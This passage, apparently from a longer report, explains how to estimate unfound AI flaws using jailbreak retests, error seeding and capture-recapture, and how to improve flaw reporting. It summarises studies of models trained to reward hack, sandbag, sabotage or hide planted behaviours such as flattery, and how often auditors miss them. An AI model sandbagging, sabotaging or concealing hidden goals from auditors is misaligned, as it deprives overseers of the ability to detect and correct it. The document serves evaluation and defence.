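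Trying new wording takes less work and can change the results a lot. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guard models, which serve as safeguard classifiers. The model that did best on 1,300 prompts from public collections got 91.0% of them right, but only 33.8% of 145 prompts that the researchers had written. A developer who tested only the public prompts would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on new ones. Another guard model scored lower overall but dropped only 6.5 percentage points on the new prompts.

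### Old jailbreaks on new models

A new release may keep many of its predecessor's patches, since the developer can reuse classifiers and training data. Old jailbreaks tend to work less well on newer models. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried 11 known methods on 12 models from OpenAI and Meta in *JailMeter*, the drop in success rates on newer models was clearest within a single model family.

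However, an average can hide a serious weakness, because an attacker who can try many attacks can use whichever works best. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reran 30 published attacks on ten models. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 29.5% on the much newer GPT-5.1. Six of the attacks never worked on GPT-5.1, but one worked 94% of the time. On OpenAI's downloadable model GPT-OSS-120B, the average was only 9%, but one attack succeeded 82% of the time.

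Old attacks are also the ones developers have had the most opportunity to train against. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used an automated search to develop a separate collection of attacks against each of four generations of Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models, then tried each collection on the other generations. On Gemma 4, attacks developed on earlier generations succeeded 1.4% to 2.8% of the time, compared with 12.3% for attacks developed on Gemma 4 itself. Testing only the old attacks would have made Gemma 4 look four to nine times as safe.

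Patching can't explain all of this difference. Attacks developed on later generations also did badly on Gemma 1, with success rates of 4.7% to 7.9%, compared with 21.3% for attacks developed on Gemma 1 itself. Google couldn't have trained Gemma 1 to resist attacks that didn't exist yet. An attack may therefore fail on a new model just because it was developed on another one, so when old jailbreaks fail in a retest, that is weaker evidence that the developer fixed something.

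Newer models aren't always safer, either. Mitra's fresh search succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3, up from 19.0% on Gemma 2. Mitra treats the rise as suggestive because there were only three runs per model, and because a larger AI judge rechecked answers the original judge had called harmful and agreed on only 74% of them.

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, found rises in two of four families. They gave the same 726 prompts, written by 26 professional red teamers, to four models and their successors:

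| Older model | Newer model | Success on older | Success on newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives lower ones for the older GPT and Claude models, but both versions show a rise. The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright much less often, which may partly explain the rise. The prompts concerned illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour in general, so the results provide little evidence about jailbreaks for weapons, where developers have concentrated their safeguards.

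A model can change between tests without changing its name. In early 2024, *JailbreakRadar* (2024) repeated a set of attacks every two weeks. Most became less effective on GPT-3.5 after a February update, while results for GPT-4 were steadier. The researchers noted that companies often improve safeguards without announcing it, so outsiders may not know which version of a model a jailbreak report applies to.

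An assessor can reasonably give a new model some credit for resisting its predecessor's jailbreaks. But these results suggest that a new search for jailbreaks will usually reveal much more vulnerability than retrying the old ones, and the old record can't show how much more.

### Patches that block more than the reported case

Patching can make models safer, and a good patch can block far more than the prompt somebody reported. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) gives early evidence for this. The researchers gave their defences one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations on each example, and the researchers used these to retrain a classifier. New attacks using the same strategies became more than 240 times less likely to succeed, and attacks using modified strategies that the classifier had not seen became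 more than 15 times less likely. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

The generated variations accounted for most of the improvement. Retraining without them left an average success rate of 12% across both sets of attacks, compared with about 1.3% with them. The researchers also tried a filter based on text patterns, which worked well against the original strategies but lost much more of its advantage than retraining did against the modified ones. A developer's choice of method therefore partly determines whether a patch blocks a few prompts or a whole technique.

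Some newer defences need no examples of jailbreaks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes one that rejected 96.4% of attacks after training on plainly worded harmful requests. Adding two families of jailbreaks to the training data raised this only to 96.6%. In both cases, the defence needlessly refused about 10% of requests on a test for over-caution.

Results like these make it more plausible that 40 patches could remove hundreds of flaws, but they don't show that any particular developer's patches did so. Peng and colleagues modified strategies that the classifier already had examples of, whereas a real attacker may invent an entirely new one. Even at a rejection rate of 96.4%, someone who tried 50 different attacks would expect nearly two to get through.

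Peng and colleagues also point out that rapid patching works best when each failure does little harm and the developer notices it quickly. A fraudster who needs a jailbreak every day for months gives the developer many chances to spot and block it. Someone who needs a single answer about a weapon may get it before the developer learns of the jailbreak.

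## How can one measure what searchers miss?

A short list of reported jailbreaks may mean that searchers missed most of the flaws, and the list itself can't show how many they missed. The most direct way to find out is to plant flaws and count how many the searchers find.

### Planting flaws

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces this method, called error seeding, to Harlan Mills of IBM in 1972. Suppose an organiser secretly plants 20 flaws in a program, and testers find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. The testers found 75% of the planted flaws. If the real flaws were equally hard to find, the testers found about 75% of those too, so the program had about 40 real flaws and about 10 remain. This estimate is rough because only 20 flaws were planted. The testers' true success rate could be from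 about 51% to 91%, which would put the number of real flaws between 33 and 59.

Error seeding is most useful when searchers find no real flaws. In the worked example, an assessor could calculate *s*, the chance of a clean record despite a flaw, only by guessing how many attempts searchers had made and how likely each was to work. Planted flaws make these guesses unnecessary. If searchers find 15 of 20 planted flaws and no real ones, *s* is about 0.25 for a flaw like the planted ones, and the assessor can lower the probability of such a flaw from, say, 50% to 20%. If searchers can't tell planted flaws from real ones and report both in the usual way, *s* also accounts for searchers who find a flaw but don't report it.

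However, real flaws may be unlike planted ones. Briand and colleagues cite the software engineer John Musa, who argued that planted flaws are much easier to find. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) reports the opposite. In thousands of random sets of tests on programs with known faults, those that experienced engineers had planted by hand were harder to detect than real ones. The real faults all came from one program, so this may not hold generally. But an assessor can't adjust for the difference without knowing whether planted flaws are easier or harder to find.

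DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planted flaws on a large scale for its AI Cyber Challenge. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the final in 2025, when seven teams' AI systems searched open-source programs for about 143 hours. The organisers modelled most of the flaws on historical ones but made them by hand, so that the AI models could not have memorised them. The systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws, or 77%, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. (Zhang and colleagues count 63 planted flaws in the projects that counted towards the score.)

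DARPA reported that the systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. By Mills's method, the programs would have had about 23 real flaws, leaving only five to find. That total is hard to believe for 54 million lines of code, because OpenAI's agents later confirmed 948 serious flaws in Linux alone. The planted flaws were probably not a fair sample of the real ones, since two thirds of the real flaws were in Java programs, compared with 37% of the planted flaws in the scored projects.

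### Models with planted behaviour

Researchers can plant a flaw in an AI model by training it to misbehave. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The goal was a form of reward hacking, meaning chasing a high score in training instead of doing the task properly. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to give a useful success rate, since the result is compatible with anything from about 19% to 99%.

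People can't play such a game again once they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent solved the same game in 13% of runs, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. Tools for examining the model's internal workings and searching its training data were key to its success. The public has neither for a leading closed model, so an outsider who can only chat with the model would probably succeed less often.

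Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained them all not to confess. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour 35.5% of the time, with ten guesses allowed. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%.

The success rates behind these averages differ widely between behaviours. The investigator noticed a model withholding information to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs, but it noticed a model deferring to users who were wrong in only 17. When the researchers added reports from a second automated tester, the first figure fell to 37 and the second rose to 41, while the overall success rate fell slightly. Success with one behaviour is therefore a poor guide to success with another, and an assessor who wants to know whether searchers would catch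 excessive agreement has to plant that behaviour.

The investigator's success rate also depends on how researchers plant a behaviour. For the same 14 behaviours, averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained with the method that made them easiest to audit, and 22.2% of the time with the method that made them hardest. Nobody knows which method, if either, produces flaws like those that arise by accident.

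Searchers sometimes report flaws that aren't there. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave auditors five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. After up to 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly and had wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With up to 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly. The researchers had built these models to fool the auditors, so accidental flaws may be easier to find. A test with planted flaws should include some clean models, because otherwise a searcher who flags every model would get a perfect score.

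Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's summaries and scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but the evidence was overlooked among thousands of transcripts. Searchers can therefore trigger a flaw and still miss it if nobody reads the output carefully.

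Planted flaws can also test how well a public crowd searches. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a European Space Agency contest to reconstruct hidden triggers that the organisers had planted in forecasting models. Only half of the 217 teams scored better than a blank answer would have. An organiser who counted every team as a capable searcher would have overestimated the search effort by a factor of about two.

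A developer could give testers a separate copy of its model that reveals a harmless secret under certain conditions, but it should not plant a dangerous flaw in a model that a billion people use. A contest organiser could include one model with a deliberately weakened classifier. Either test would show how well people search for the kinds of flaws that its designer thought of, but flaws that neither the searchers nor the designer had imagined would remain just as hard to find.

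### Comparing what two teams find

Without planting any flaws, two teams can estimate how many they have both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many animals in the next catch are marked.

Suppose one team finds 30 flaws and another finds 20, with 10 in common. The second team found a third of the first team's flaws. If it also found a third of all the flaws, then its 20 must be a third of the total:

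total ≈ 30 × 20 / 10 = 60

The teams have found 40 different flaws between them, so about 20 remain.

This assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a flaw the first team found than any other flaw. But people who attack AI models read the same forums and try the same ideas, so their findings overlap more than those of independent teams would, and the estimate comes out too low. If the model had another 60 flaws that appear only in languages neither team speaks, the estimate would still be 60, although the true total would be 120.

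The estimate can be too low even if the teams share no habits, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose a model has 20 easy flaws, which each team has an 80% chance of finding, and 200 hard ones, which each team has a 5% chance of finding. Each team will find about 26 flaws, about 13 of which the other team will also find. The estimate will be about 50 flaws, when the true number is 220.

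Experiments confirm that the estimates tend to be low. Briand and colleagues tested the method on reviews by NASA software professionals, who had separately searched documents whose defects the researchers already knew. With fewer than four reviewers, no version of the method was accurate enough. With four or five, a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others had a typical error of 5% to 16%. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found underestimates and proposed correcting them with a factor based on experience. For AI models, such a factor would have to come from earlier models, whose flaws may have been easier or harder to find.

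Using more searchers helps less if they are all AI models with the same blind spots. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten AI models could rediscover known software flaws, with four attempts each. All ten found 21 of the flaws, and none found 11 others, nine of which were in C programs. The 21 shared finds increase the overlap between the models and the 11 missed flaws never appear in the data, so an estimate of the total number of flaws based on these models would tend to be too low.

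An estimate can also be badly wrong without looking wrong. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to count actions by AI agents that were missing from every log. In a test with real logging failures, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs that passed integrity checks. Theodoro then ran a simulation in which records of actions that one of the logs could not show were a fifth more likely to go missing. The interval now contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. Theodoro concludes that people have to check the method's conditions by examining how the logs work, because they can't tell from the estimate whether those conditions hold.

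Public jailbreak reports would also cause an error in the other direction, making the estimate too high, because bounties usually don't pay for duplicates and searchers may not report them. Suppose the second team in the first example had left out five of the ten flaws that the first team had already reported. Its list would have shrunk to 15, with five in common, and the estimate would have risen from 60 to 30 × 15 / 5 = 90. An organiser using this method should therefore pay for duplicates and keep the teams apart until they finish.

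Shared habits and hard-to-find flaws both push the estimate down, so capture-recapture is better at showing that many flaws remain than at showing that few do. It also fails when both teams find nothing, because the formula then divides zero by zero. In that case, only planted flaws can show whether the teams would have found anything.

### Recording the failures as well as the finds

Most public searchers will never track their hours, but contest organisers can record everyone who starts, including those who give up, and how long they work. AI agents can log every attempt automatically. These records would show how many attempts failed, which is missing from nearly all public evidence about jailbreaks.

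The record is more useful if the target stays the same. Taylor and colleagues kept their five models unchanged through both stages, so the small improvement in the second can't have come from changes to them. A developer could keep one dated version of a model and its classifiers available to approved testers for a year. Failed attempts would then accumulate, as they do for a cipher. But that version would contain flaws the developer had since fixed elsewhere, so access would have to be limited. The results would also apply only partly to newer models.

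Searchers should also report their results separately for each class of failure. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives its automated search a fixed number of queries and reports how many distinct, verified flaws it found per unit of time and how many of six categories of threat it reached. Experts check a sample of the finds for false alarms. A public record on these lines might look like this, with invented numbers:

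| Class of failure | People who searched | Hours | Verified finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | 150 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Hijacking an agent | 40 | 600 | 9 |
| Wrong advice about medicines | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the two middle columns, the model would seem equally safe on weapons and medicines. The columns show that nobody has looked for wrong advice about medicines, so a developer or charity could pay pharmacists to look for it.

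Developers also decide which reports to count. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* recommends that they publish examples of the reports they accept and reject, with as much detail as is safe. This would make it harder for developers to leave a serious jailbreak out of the count by rating it as minor. Even good records can't include attempts by criminals and spies, who have no reason to log them.

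### Making flaws easier to report

Some people don't search at all because they fear a ban or a lawsuit. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) introduced *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 authors that calls for better protection for outside researchers. The paper lists three obstacles: a lack of legal protection, too few reporting channels, and no culture of reporting flaws.

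A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow its rules. It could bring in cautious academics, who may look in different places from hobbyists and are more likely to publish. A criminal could falsely claim to be a researcher. A developer could guard against this by requiring testers to register first, though that would put off people who want to stay anonymous. A safe harbour also doesn't give people a reason to test things they find boring.

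Other people find a flaw but don't know where to send it. FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers released on July 1, 2026, lets anyone describe a flaw in any general-purpose AI system and prepare a single report for all the organisations it affects. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, point out that filling in forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. FLARE-AI requires answers to only six questions, and people who want to give more detail can answer up to 30.

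*FLARE-AI* (2026), the paper behind the tool, reviewed 12 existing reporting systems and found that organisations rarely share the reports they receive. The tool can send reports to CERT/CC, among other places. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. Its experts review a report and, if it merits action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

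At its launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It should help reports reach every developer affected by a flaw, but it can't make those developers respond. It also doesn't release anyone from a confidentiality agreement. Because it collects reports of flaws, it won't record people who searched and found nothing.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a more ambitious system, an independent clearing house for jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year, check the reporters' identities, and grade each jailbreak by a standard that all the leading developers had helped to write. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited time to fix the problem before the finder could publish the jailbreak. The developers would fund the rewards. The clearing house would also publish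 how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were, and how long the developer took to fix them.

These statistics would reduce the problem of secrecy without revealing how any jailbreak works. In the earlier biological weapons example, a long search with no confidential reports let the developer lower its estimate of the probability that a jailbreak existed to 31%, while the public's estimate stayed at 48%. If finders reported to a clearing house that published its totals, the public could reach 31% too. Lowering the estimate much further would require searching in new places, which a clearing house can't do by itself.

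### What developers object to

The most serious objection is that better reporting could spread working attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that publishing a powerful jailbreak before a fix is dangerous, and they would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential even after the fix. But a clearing house would hold working jailbreaks for many leading models in one place, making it an attractive target for thieves. Telling every affected developer at once also risks a leak from the least careful of them. For a model that people have already downloaded, no waiting period is long enough, because the developer can't repair the copies.

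Publishing only totals avoids most of this danger, but a criminal could still use the figures to choose the weakest model. FAR.AI's leaderboard already gives criminals similar information, which buyers and regulators also need.

Google and OpenAI also object that jailbreaks are hard to fix. Google says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and OpenAI calls cases of forbidden content "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples, as Peng and colleagues showed. The objection is stronger for flattery or bias, which a filter can't simply block. But even a flaw that takes a year to fix is worth counting, because people who rely on the model in the meantime need to know about it.

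Developers also have a reason to prefer private reports, or none, because they fear lawsuits, so a voluntary clearing house might attract mainly the developers with the best records. Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect pressure from regulators to help. Until every leading developer takes part, a model may be missing from the statistics either because nobody has broken it or because its developer never joined.
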